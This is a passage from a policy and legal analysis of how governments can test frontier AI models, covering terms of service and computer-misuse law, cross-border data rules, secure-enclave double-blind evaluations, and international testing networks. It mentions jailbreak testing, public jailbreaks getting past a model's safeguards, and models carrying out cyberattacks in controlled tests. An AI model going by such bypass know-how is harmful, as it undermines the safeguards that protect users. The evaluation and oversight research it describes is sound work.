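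More recent tests give different estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that NIST put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, about four months behind the leading American systems. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 multi-stage attacks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate, non-identical assessment. Anthropic measured a much smaller difference in September. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for a Mythos model whose version the newspaper does not give.

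In November an Israeli firm, A Security, tested how well models could find flaws planted in web applications. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of them, more than any of the five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The test included no Anthropic models. Open models may have nearly caught up with closed ones on shorter tasks like these while remaining well behind on long attacks, which would fit AISI's July results. A state that tests open models should therefore be most careful about inferring from them how well closed models can carry out a long attack.

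### Buying access to a closed model

A testing institute can open an account and query a closed model that is on public sale without special permission, but it has to accept the developer's terms of service, which often forbid the most useful tests. OpenAI's terms have prohibited customers from bypassing its safety measures, and Anthropic's usage policy has allowed jailbreaking only with the company's permission. The Chinese company DeepSeek bans robots and spiders in its terms, according to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. An institute that used a program to put thousands of questions to the chatbot's website might break that rule, though programs can use DeepSeek's API instead.

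A developer that notices a breach will most likely close the account, which it can do immediately and without a court. It could also sue for breach of contract, but it would struggle to show much financial loss. A foreign institute might not be immune from that suit in the United States. Ofcom won its case against 4chan because it had acted as a regulator, whereas buying a subscription looks much more like commercial activity.

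Computer-misuse law is a more serious risk because it can make the tester a criminal. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. In *Van Buren v United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the second prohibition narrowly, holding that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money had not broken this law because he was entitled to use the database. By the same reasoning, a customer who sends forbidden prompts through a valid account has probably broken a contract but not committed this crime.

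The risk is greater once the developer has closed the account. In *Facebook v Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a company violated the Act by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its internet addresses. An institute that reopened a closed account under a false name would be in a similar position.

British law could apply to the same conduct if the tester was in London. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person in Britain can commit an offence by knowingly gaining unauthorised access to a computer abroad. Access is unauthorised if the person entitled to control it has not consented to access of that kind. A prosecutor could argue that a developer whose terms forbid jailbreaking has not consented to it, although prosecuting a government tester for this would be surprising.

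Official testers have no general exemption. The American statute exempts lawfully authorized work by American law-enforcement and intelligence agencies, which may not cover CAISI and does not cover foreign institutes. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy is about finding security flaws, so it might not protect someone testing whether a model will give advice about weapons. A later administration could also withdraw it. In Britain, the police and intelligence agencies can get legal authority to enter computers, but AISI is neither. The 1990 Act also has no public-interest defence for researchers.

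A legislature could remove domestic legal barriers by exempting its testing institute from its computer-misuse law and declaring that contract terms against testing have no effect. If Chile passed such a law, it would protect a Chilean tester from Chilean prosecutors but would not bind American ones, and the developer could still close the tester's account.

For most institutes, the practical approach is to ask permission for the harder tests and use ordinary accounts for the rest. One advantage of ordinary accounts over official access is that the developer can't give testers a more careful version than other customers get if it doesn't know who they are. An institute that keeps to the terms of service can use these accounts to check whether the product on sale behaves like the model the developer submitted for testing.

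### If Chinese developers stop releasing weights

In August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks before releasing them because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company used the time to test the model and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). The delay shows that a Chinese developer can treat dangerous abilities as a reason to wait, and the next developer to do so might wait longer.

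Developers could also stop releasing models openly for commercial reasons. The House Homeland Security Committee describes open release as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and believes that the "monetization phase has begun". Moonshot's stricter licence for Kimi K3 fits this view, since it lets the company seek payment from large businesses that host the model. The Chinese government could also use its export-control law to forbid a release. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that relying on open models carries more political risk than people commonly assume.

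Chinese companies still have good reasons to publish weights. ITPro reports that they have openly put market share ahead of near-term revenue. Publishing weights also lets other companies run a model, which can help a developer reach more users when it is as short of computing power as Moonshot was in July.

If Chinese developers stopped releasing open-weight models, the ones governments had already downloaded would soon be out of date. To test a new Chinese model, a government would need an account that the developer could close, or an agreement with a company that might need Beijing's approval to sign it. The government's test questions might also go to servers in China. Developers elsewhere would not replace these models quickly because, according to the House committee, the United States has no open-weight model that competes with the Chinese ones on price and performance. The gap between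 the best open and closed models would probably grow well beyond AISI's figure of four to seven months.

A state that depends on open models can prepare for this fairly cheaply. It can store a copy of each major release and obtain enough hardware to run it. It can also ask Chinese developers for early access to test their models while they are still releasing the weights, since a developer gives up very little by granting access a week before anyone can download the model.

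## What may cross a border when a government tests a model?

A government that runs downloaded weights on its own computers can keep its test questions and the model's answers within its borders. When the model runs on the developer's computers abroad, a test sends information across a border in both directions, and the laws of at least two countries may restrict that transfer.

| What moves | Law that may restrict it | Who has to obey |
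|---|---|---|
| Questions about weapons or software flaws | The testing state's secrecy law and export rules | The institute's staff and contractors |
| The model's answers | The home state's export and nuclear-secrecy law | Mainly the developer |
| The developer's secrets | Contracts and trade-secret law; Article 78 of the AI Act in the EU; data law in China | The institute, which must keep them confidential; in China, the developer |
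| Users' personal data | Data-protection law, usually that of the users' country | The developer and, in most cases, the institute |
| The findings | The testing state's secrecy law and any agreement with the developer | The institute |

Most tests of a model's dangerous abilities involve only questions, answers and findings. Testers need the developer's secrets when they ask how it built the model, and personal data when they investigate how customers used the model.

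### The testing state's own secrets

AISI's staff are civil servants, so the Official Secrets Act 1989 applies to them. A civil servant or government contractor commits a crime by making a damaging disclosure about defence, intelligence or certain other subjects without lawful authority. Test questions could fall under the Act if they revealed what British intelligence knows about a foreign weapons programme, or what government scientists think is a workable route to a weapon.

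The British government can authorise its staff to show its own secrets to a developer. It needs an ally's agreement to show secrets that the ally supplied, because governments share intelligence on the understanding that the recipient will ask before passing it on. The Act also gives Britain little power over an American engineer who reads the questions in California, so Britain would have to rely on a contract, or on the US government to vet the engineer and punish a leak.

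The American system is similar. An executive order sets the classification levels, and criminal statutes punish people who disclose national-defence information without permission. These rules bind CAISI's staff and anyone else with a security clearance.

Most test questions are not classified. Testers keep them confidential mainly to stop developers from training models on them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 31 models that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of about half of them. No secrecy law protects these questions, so a tester who sends them abroad can rely only on the developer's promise.

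### Nuclear and other technical data

Under an unusually strict rule in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about how to design or make nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, unless the government has declassified it. The Act can therefore cover something a private person worked out. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, although the author said he had relied on public sources. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, and no higher court ruled on the order.

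A model that answered a weapons question by combining public facts would raise the same problem. The Act's criminal provisions apply to anyone who passes on such information intending to harm the United States or help another country, or with reason to believe it will have that effect. A developer that let a foreign institute collect these answers would therefore be taking a serious risk. Britain and the United States have exchanged nuclear secrets under a treaty since 1958, but that treaty doesn't by itself allow an AI company to send a model's answers to AISI.

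The US government can test for nuclear knowledge more easily. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, began testing an Anthropic model in a top-secret environment. The agency later gave Anthropic a list of warning signs for a filter, written so that engineers could use it without seeing the most sensitive material.

Other American controls cover unclassified technical data. The State Department licenses exports of information about weapons, and the Energy Department controls help for foreign civil nuclear programmes. The Commerce Department's export rules cover information needed to produce certain dangerous pathogens. These rules mainly bind the developer as the exporter. Limits on re-export can also bind a foreign institute, though the United States would struggle to enforce them against another government.

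The unclassified controls mostly exempt published information, so a model's answer can usually cross a border without a licence if it repeats a textbook, but may need one if it goes well beyond the scientific literature.

The EU also restricts the electronic export of listed technology. A test question rarely contains enough detail to fall under this restriction, but the marking guide might, because it has to describe a correct answer. An institute can reduce the risk by sending only the questions and marking the answers in its own country.

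### The developer's secrets and Article 78

The European Commission can demand a developer's source code and unpublished test results under the AI Act, and Article 78 requires it to keep them confidential. According to the Commission's *Recital 167*, everyone involved in applying the Act has this duty and must protect trade secrets, intellectual property and other confidential business information, as well as national security, classified information and the integrity of legal proceedings.

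The duty therefore covers the AI Office and the outside experts it hires. It does not bind AISI or CAISI, which do not apply the Act. ENISA's position is less clear. It would be covered when it helped the AI Office evaluate a model, but probably not when it used Mythos under its own agreement with Anthropic.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies, because regulators must meet a "strictly necessary" standard that the Act does not define, while a company can often obstruct access just by claiming that something is a trade secret. This seems too pessimistic for frontier models, because the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access. The objection is stronger once the Commission has the information. If an evaluation finds a serious danger, the developer may argue that the evidence would reveal how its model works, and the public may then get a warning without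 the reasons for it.

Outside the EU, other rules protect the developer. A US statute makes it a crime for federal employees, including CAISI's, to disclose without legal authority trade secrets they learn at work. Developers working with AISI depend more on their agreements with the institute and on the ordinary law of confidence.

### Users' personal data

An institute can usually test a model with invented names and records. It may need real conversations if it is investigating a crime or an accident, or checking whether a developer's monitoring catches dangerous users.

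The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to public bodies as well as companies, so it binds a national testing institute. A parallel regulation binds EU bodies such as the AI Office and ENISA. The GDPR does not cover work that a member state does to protect its national security. This exclusion might exempt an institute inside an intelligence agency but not one inside a science ministry.

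An institute needs one of the grounds listed in the GDPR to send personal data out of the EU. The simplest is a Commission decision that the destination protects data well enough. For the United States, the Commission's 2023 decision covers companies that have joined a certification scheme. Otherwise, an institute can use approved contract clauses or, in narrow circumstances, an exception such as the one for important reasons of public interest.

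Under Article 48, a company can't hand over personal data just because a court or administrative authority outside the EU has ordered it to. The order must be based on an international agreement, or the company must have another ground for the transfer. If Chile's testing institute ordered OpenAI's Irish subsidiary to produce Europeans' conversations, the Chilean statute alone would not justify the transfer. If the subsidiary complied, it would risk a fine of up to 4 per cent of the group's worldwide turnover.

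### Article 36 of China's Data Security Law

China has a similar rule that is not limited to personal data. Article 36 of the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2021) bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without official approval. The law defines data as any record of information, so Article 36 could cover a model's weights, training records and logs. Chen (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, classes the rule as a blocking statute.

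The rule binds the company that hands over the data. A company that breaks it can be fined 100,000 to 1 million yuan. If the consequences are serious, the fine can reach 5 million yuan and the company can lose its business licence. The managers responsible can also be fined. A company that wants permission may not know where to apply, because the law does not identify the authority that grants it (Gibson Dunn, 2021).

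Suppose AISI asks Moonshot for the training records of Kimi K3, which are on a server in Beijing. DigiChina's *Translation* (2021) renders the bodies covered by Article 36 as "justice or law enforcement institutions". AISI is not a court and can't punish anyone, so Moonshot could argue that the article does not apply. That argument would be weaker against the AI Office, which can fine companies, because the Chinese term for law enforcement often includes administrative regulators. If Parliament gave AISI regulatory powers, Chinese developers might then need Beijing's approval before answering its questions.

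Moonshot would have to consider other rules even if AISI stayed as it is. Article 31 restricts the export of "important data" to any recipient, and illegal exporters can be fined up to 10 million yuan. Chinese ministries and regions list which data counts as important. China also has separate rules on state secrets and can impose export controls on data.

Article 35 lets Chinese police and state-security bodies obtain data for national security or a criminal investigation if they follow a strict approval procedure, and companies have to cooperate. If a foreign institute puts secret questions to a model on Moonshot's servers in China, the Chinese government could lawfully obtain any that Moonshot keeps.

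### A secret biology test

Suppose a European agency has written 300 questions to test whether a model could help someone work with dangerous pathogens. The questions are confidential but not classified, and they contain no personal data. The model the agency wants to test belongs to an American company and runs on computers in Virginia.

The agency could send the questions to the developer through an API, but it would have to trust the company not to read them, keep them or let them leak into later training, even by accident. A contract and a promise not to log the questions would help, but the agency couldn't check that the company had complied. If the company did store the questions, an American court could order it to produce them, as the CLOUD Act cases showed. The agency would also have to trust that the developer was running the model it claimed to be running, rather than a more cautious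 version.

The developer would take a risk too, particularly if it switched off the safeguards. It would have to trust the agency to store the answers securely and to stop outsiders from using the agency's account.

ENISA's use of Mythos raised the second kind of risk. After Anthropic offered access in May 2026, the EU still had to create "an appropriate framework guaranteeing secure access", according to an EU source quoted by Pisonero Hernández. The EU has not published the framework's details. Since Mythos can find unknown software flaws and write attacks that exploit them, the framework presumably had to limit who could use the account and protect the results. Stolen results could be as dangerous as a stolen account because they might describe unfixed flaws.

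Anthropic's terms also affect what ENISA can do with its findings. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* reports that Anthropic had just allowed members of Project Glasswing, the programme ENISA was joining, to share findings with outsiders, including regulators and the press. If the same terms apply to ENISA, it can tell the AI Office about the software flaws it finds with Mythos. The terms may not cover what ENISA learns about Mythos itself, which would be more useful for enforcing the AI Act.

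### Bringing the model to the agency

If the developer gave the agency the weights, the agency could run the biology test on its own machines, and neither the questions nor the answers would leave Europe. The developer would have to trust the agency not to lose a model that may have cost billions of dollars to build, or let another government copy it. The developer might also need an American export licence. The agency would still have to take the developer's word that the weights were those of the model on sale, unless it compared the two models' answers.

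Developers rarely agree to give evaluators direct access to a model's weights. Trask and colleagues write that some evaluators do get this access when a test requires it, but most of them have very close ties to the developer, such as its own employees. They know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights in readable form just to keep its test questions secret.

CAISI can use a related method in the United States. The Decoder reports that its 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow tests in classified environments, which are buildings and networks that the government has approved for secret material and where only people with a clearance can work. CAISI could base questions there on intelligence reports, and specialists from other agencies could read the answers without anyone declassifying the material.

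The developer may not have to give CAISI a copy of the weights. American cloud companies run data centres approved for classified work, and the developer could install its model in one of them. CAISI has not published a detailed account of such a test, so it is hard to know who controls the model during testing.

This works partly because the developer and the tester answer to the same government, which can clear staff on both sides. The European agency would need the United States to approve the export and its own government to approve the facility. If the developer's engineers had to help in person, they would also need clearances that both governments accepted.

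### Running the test in a sealed environment

The agency and the developer could also use a secure enclave, a computing environment whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to prove that it is genuine. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave shuts down.

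To run the biology test, the agency and the developer would first agree on the software. The enclave would produce a signed fingerprint of the software it was running, a step called attestation, and each side would check it against the agreed version. The developer would then encrypt and send the weights, and the agency would do the same with its questions. The test would start only after both had approved the code. The enclave would return the answers to the agency and then erase everything.

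The developer may want to hide code that reveals how its model works, and the agency may want to hide code that reveals how it marks the answers. PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined, lets each side hide parts of its code. The hidden parts may use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

The agency and the developer therefore need to trust each other much less. They still have to trust that the cloud company and the chipmaker won't collude against them, and that no flaw in the software lets data escape. They also have to trust the chipmaker's lowest-level software, which outsiders can't inspect.

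### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

OpenMined first tried this with staff from AISI and Anthropic in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the rehearsal, which used no real secrets. GPT-2, an old open model from OpenAI, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud with an Nvidia H100 chip. Each side also published a fake version of its material so that the other could write code without seeing the original.

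OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that a 2024 pilot did not reach its main goal of protecting two organisations' actual secrets. The pilot did not hide the model's design, which a real developer would want to protect. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

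A second pilot, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2026, did use real secrets. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google keeps private. AVERI, an American non-profit that audits AI, used questions from AILuminate, a benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The questions had never been put to any model and covered subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm, and chemical and biological weapons. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. The technical paper gives no safety scores for Gemini because the aim was to find out whether the method worked.

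*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states that the evaluators could not see Gemini's weights and Google could not see the evaluators' questions. The technical paper is more cautious, reporting that AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code because some of it was proprietary and rewriting it would have taken too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. Outsiders also could not rebuild part of the enclave's operating system to check that it matched the published code.

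A bigger limitation is that the evaluators had to trust Google while trying to hide their questions from it. Google developed the model, owned the cloud and ran the services that signed and checked the enclave's fingerprint. The pilot is therefore some evidence that a developer and a government institute can agree to work this way, but weaker evidence that a dishonest developer could not have read the questions. The European agency would do better to choose a cloud company unconnected to the developer and have an independent party check the attestation.

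Model size is another problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, but the largest models need many chips working together. The sealed machines would have to exchange data constantly, and an observer might learn something about the model from the timing of the messages. Trask and colleagues found in both pilots that legal agreements and code review took the most effort. Speed is a smaller obstacle, because the chips' encryption slows computing by less than 5 per cent.

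### What sealing does not change legally

The agency and the developer would still have to decide where to put the sealed machine. Putting it in Virginia would send the questions out of Europe, while putting it in Frankfurt would send the weights out of the United States, for which the developer may need a licence. American export rules do not treat unclassified technology as exported when it is sent or stored with strong end-to-end encryption, as long as no third party can decrypt it. But the machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model. The developer could argue that the rule still applies because nobody in Germany can read them, though it would be wise to ask the Commerce Department before relying on that.

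The agency has to read the model's answers to mark the test, so any controlled information in them still reaches Europe. Sealing may even make it harder for the developer to comply with export law, because the developer can't see the answers.

If the questions were classified, the agency's government would also have to approve the enclave for secret material. A commercial cloud machine doesn't get that approval just because its chip encrypts the data, so the method currently suits questions that are confidential but not classified, like those in both 2026 tests.

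The agency would also have to decide what to tell the developer afterwards. If the model gave dangerous help on 40 of the 300 questions, the developer would need examples to fix the problem, but each example shared would make the test less useful for the next model. The agency could hold back most of the questions and write new ones on the same subjects for the developer.

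## Can a state rely on tests run by other governments?

A government that cannot test a closed model itself could use results from one that can. Regulators do this in other industries. Many countries allow new Boeing aircraft to fly largely because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved them, and repeat only part of the agency's work.

### What the relying state needs

Suppose Chile asks Britain whether a new American model could break into power stations, and Britain's AISI replies that the risk is low. Chile can't do much with this answer unless it knows how AISI ran the test, because small choices can change a score considerably. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics problems. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that their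 scores differed by more than five percentage points. The institutes found out why only after sharing their code and the model's answers. They had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final number in different ways. After corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, close to the American score of 96.4.

The American and British institutes gave the same model a reading test. The American institute wrote its instructions to the model more carefully and scored it at 82.7, while the British institute scored it at 73.3. In a test of hacking ability, a similar difference would make the model look safer in the less careful tester's results.

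Chile also needs the results themselves, because a judgement of "low risk" depends partly on the defender. A model that fails against well-maintained British networks may succeed against older Chilean ones. Chile would want to know which version AISI tested, whether the safeguards were on, how many attempts the model had, and where it got stuck. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should disclose as much as possible about their aims and methods but withhold dangerous material, such as biological test questions and successful jailbreaks. This is sensible, but Chile would need the withheld material to repeat the test.

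Chile must also trust the testing government to report findings that harm its own companies. In aviation, this kind of trust broke down over the Boeing 737 MAX. The US regulator, the FAA, had let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work, and two crashes killed 346 people. After the second, in March 2019, China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. European regulators then reviewed it themselves before letting it fly again.

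The American record on AI is short. In November 2024 the US institute published an unflattering finding about an American model: publicly known jailbreaks mostly got past the safeguards of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That was under an earlier administration, and the model had already been on sale for about a month. The centre has since been told to guard American technology against foreign regulation, and by November 2026 it had reportedly stopped publishing research, so foreign governments may have no new American findings to rely on.

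### The UK–US partnership

Britain and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), their AI safety institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, test at least one publicly accessible model together, and explore staff exchanges. They also intended to share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts".

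The summary doesn't mention sharing access to models, but UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes an agreement to "share model access" as well as research. The US Department of Commerce wrote of sharing "capabilities", which could just mean staff and software. Sharing model access was probably an aim, since neither institute owns the models it tests and each would normally need the developer's permission to give the other access.

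The US and UK AI Safety Institutes worked together on testing the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and they shared their results in November 2024. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) quotes AISI's description of "separate but complementary tests" of the model's biological, cyber and software abilities and its safeguards. This was cooperation between two testers that Anthropic had already given their own access to the model.

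The partnership was less useful when only one side had access to a model. In September 2026 some American organisations had access to Mythos 5.1 but AISI did not, and there is no public sign that American testers shared their access or results. The institutes had published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, two months earlier, but in that case neither government had a company of its own to protect.

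### The international network

According to NIST, ten members, including Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya, founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. A year later the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator (Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*). The network now focuses on measuring AI systems. AISI still listed the United States as a member in 2026.

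The network has published three main joint exercises.

| Exercise | Participants | Models tested | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore, with advice from other members | Llama-3.1 405B | 14, in one of three tests |
| February 2025 | Led by Singapore, Japan and the UK; several others, including the US | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | 10 |
| July 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK | Unnamed open and closed models | 9 |

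The February 2025 exercise tested safeguards with questions about privacy, crime and intellectual property. Another AI model graded the answers, and its results looked fairly similar across languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) reports that human reviewers then found discrepancies in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. A state whose people mostly speak one of these languages should therefore be cautious about relying on a safeguard test run in English. The network also warned against treating the results as a judgement on whether either model was safe or fit for release.

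The third exercise tested agents, which can use tools as well as answer questions. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each language involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. To pass, an agent had to refuse a harmful task or complete a harmless one safely. A large closed model passed about 46 per cent of the time on average, and a smaller open one about 23 per cent. These low pass rates somewhat exaggerate the danger, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to do it. The two AI graders disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually more lenient. If Chile received a foreign test result, it would therefore need to know who or what had graded it.

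In the same exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office also ran two open models on practice hacking problems to see which settings affect the results. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, barely improved the models' results, and running ten attempts instead of five made the average only slightly more certain. The choice of problem set mattered most. This work is useful because it shows which differences between two governments' tests matter.

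The network has taught its members to test in comparable ways, but none of its exercises is known to have given them access to an unreleased model. Anyone could already download the three models named in the first two exercises. Seah and colleagues do not name the models they tested, but they cite the developers' statements about which languages the main models support, so the closed models were probably already on sale. In 2026 the network completed its first guidance on best practice, which covers choosing tests, comparing results, and getting the best performance out of a model.

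### Can AISI share what it learns?

AISI's agreements with developers are not public, so outsiders don't know exactly what it may pass on. The reference to "contracts" in the 2024 memorandum suggests that some agreements limit sharing even with the US institute. Developers can also agree to sharing. When the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, it said it planned to work closely with AISI on the feedback it gave the two companies.

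AISI can most easily share what it owns. It already publishes Inspect, its testing software, and could train Chilean testers or give them unclassified test questions without asking any developer's permission. It can presumably share its overall findings about a model when the agreement allows it to publish them. A complete record of the model's answers is harder to share, because it might describe unfixed software flaws or contain information that American export rules forbid AISI to pass on. AISI is least likely to be allowed to share a developer's internal documents. Secrecy law may also prevent it from explaining a finding that rests on British intelligence.

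Chile would therefore probably get a conclusion and a general description of the method, but not the full results. Britain could ask developers to let AISI share detailed results with approved institutes. A developer might agree, because sharing the results of one test with ten governments is less work than accepting ten tests. It might also refuse, because every additional reader could leak the results, or because the White House objected.

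Chile would also have to consider AISI's incentives. Britain has no British-owned frontier developer, so it has less reason than the United States to hide bad results. But the British government wants investment from Anthropic, Google DeepMind is based in London, and AISI depends on the companies' goodwill to run future tests.

### Guarantees from the home state

A state could ask the US government to guarantee access for its own testers instead of relying on another government's tests. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend standing assurances like those that governments use for energy and defence supplies. The developer's home state would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult its partners before restricting one, make exceptions for allies, and offer a remedy if it broke the agreement.

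However, the home state can withdraw the guarantee. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. They conclude that such assurances "are never fully credible". They think the problem is worse for AI because the models are controlled by private companies, which have duties to shareholders and creditors.

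A revocable guarantee could still help a tester, because a test takes only a few weeks, whereas a navigation system has to work every day. If the agreement required 60 days' notice of any restriction, an institute could finish testing the models it already had and keep what it had learned. Withdrawal would then mainly affect the next model. A public agreement would also have given Britain something to cite in September 2026.

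A state may also have to make concessions in return for a guarantee. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for American AI technology. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that dependent states bargain with their own strengths, such as the Dutch machines that print advanced chips. This might work for a broad agreement on access to AI, but the Dutch government is unlikely to stop sales of those machines just because an institute received a model late.

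### Pooled testing and the layered strategy

Several states could also pay for one testing body. AISI's budget is about $80 million a year, so ten states could share an institute of the same size for $8 million each. If none of them hosted a frontier developer, the members would have less reason to suspect the institute of protecting a national company. Members of the network have begun to work together on a smaller scale. Singapore and South Korea, for example, jointly tested whether agents leak private data during routine tasks. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* says both sides learned about testing itself and about running tests with a partner.

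However, pooling money does not provide access. A developer or its home state could shut out all ten countries with one refusal. The members would also have to agree on who could see the results, and those with the best intelligence might withhold their most useful questions. The states could reply that most of them have no access to lose. They would at least gain a competent tester of open models, and developers seem more willing to give access to testers they consider competent.

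Woodward and Rogoyski think a state should combine negotiated access with an open-weight model downloaded onto domestic computers, shared regional capacity, trained people and ordinary cyber defence, so that it doesn't depend on any single arrangement. They also advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different producing countries, and to rehearse switching between them. They estimate that evaluation capacity and the people to run it would cost a state tens of millions of dollars a year.

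The strategy is designed mainly for states that need to use AI, and it works less well for testing. If a hospital loses access to an American model, it can switch to a Chinese one and keep most of its services running. But a government can't learn what the American model can do by testing the Chinese one. The layers could also fail together. Woodward and Rogoyski mention July 2026 reports that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models.

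They also answer the objection that the June 2026 directive was an aberration, arguing that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. The White House's request to developers in September supports this argument, although it was not a legal order. Of their layers, the state's own evaluation staff is probably the most useful for testing. Even without access to a model, the staff can judge whether another government's test was any good.

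### Certifying whole jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes a more ambitious system in which an international organisation would certify states instead of companies. The organisation would check whether each state's rules and enforcement met agreed minimum standards, and leave the state to supervise its own developers. Members would ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could stop exporting specialised chips to them.

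Under this system, Chile would rely on a certificate that the United States supervised its developers properly, and would not need to see the results for each American model. International aviation works in a similar way. A UN agency audits how well states oversee aviation safety, and the US government can stop airlines from opening new routes to the United States if their home countries' oversight is inadequate.

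The United States would struggle to qualify today, because its developers submit models for testing voluntarily. It could also choose not to join the system. Chile would then have to ban a huge range of American products or admit that the certificate meant little. Supporters can reply that the import ban becomes more effective as more states join, since no exporter wants to lose most of its markets. But the aviation system had American support from the start, and a certification system for AI would probably need it too. If the United States did join, the organisation's officials might hesitate to fail their most powerful member.

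### Britain's offer and the Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham announced that he was opening AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street. He did not mention sharing access to models or unpublished results, and AISI may not be free to share them. The offer could still help a state that wants to train testers or examine an open model.

Burnham also wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its November 2027 summit. He proposed four principles: humans should be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong; developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public good. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in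 December 2026.

The principles do not give governments a right to test models. Burnham had come closer to such a right at the United Nations in September, when he called for global standards to secure the "transparency and access" that countries need, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). In the same speech he announced an AI defence partnership with the United States.

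The Trump administration had apparently not responded to the Compact by early December, but it has opposed similar ideas. On 1 September, a White House official said the United States would press G20 members not to create AI oversight bodies (Stan 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Later that month, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president (Associated Press).

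The G20 countries, including Britain, have also endorsed the American-drafted Carolina Principles. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that the non-binding principles ask governments to regulate AI sector by sector and avoid creating new regulatory bodies for it. They also encourage governments and companies to work together on vetting new technologies. A new international inspectorate would be inconsistent with the principles, but Britain could argue that they allow common testing standards applied by existing institutes.

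British officials seem to be planning around this resistance. enikos.gr, relaying a Politico analysis, reports that they want to begin with technical standards that companies could largely oversee themselves. A formal agreement on regulation would come later, and people involved expect the United States, China or both to resist it. Britain also worries that signing formal agreements too early would alienate the White House, according to the Armenian news site mitk.am. In September, 22 countries, not including Britain or the United States, backed a declaration on frontier AI safety led by Finland and Norway.

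Common standards would make it easier for Chile to understand a British or American test, and a duty to report incidents would give it information it now gets from newspapers, but neither would give Chile's testers access to a model. The timetable is also slow. Burnham himself told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree safeguards, and Andrew Strait, who led work on societal resilience at AISI until August, thinks fully developed standards would take years. Chile could accept AISI's offer of expertise without waiting for the G20 to agree.
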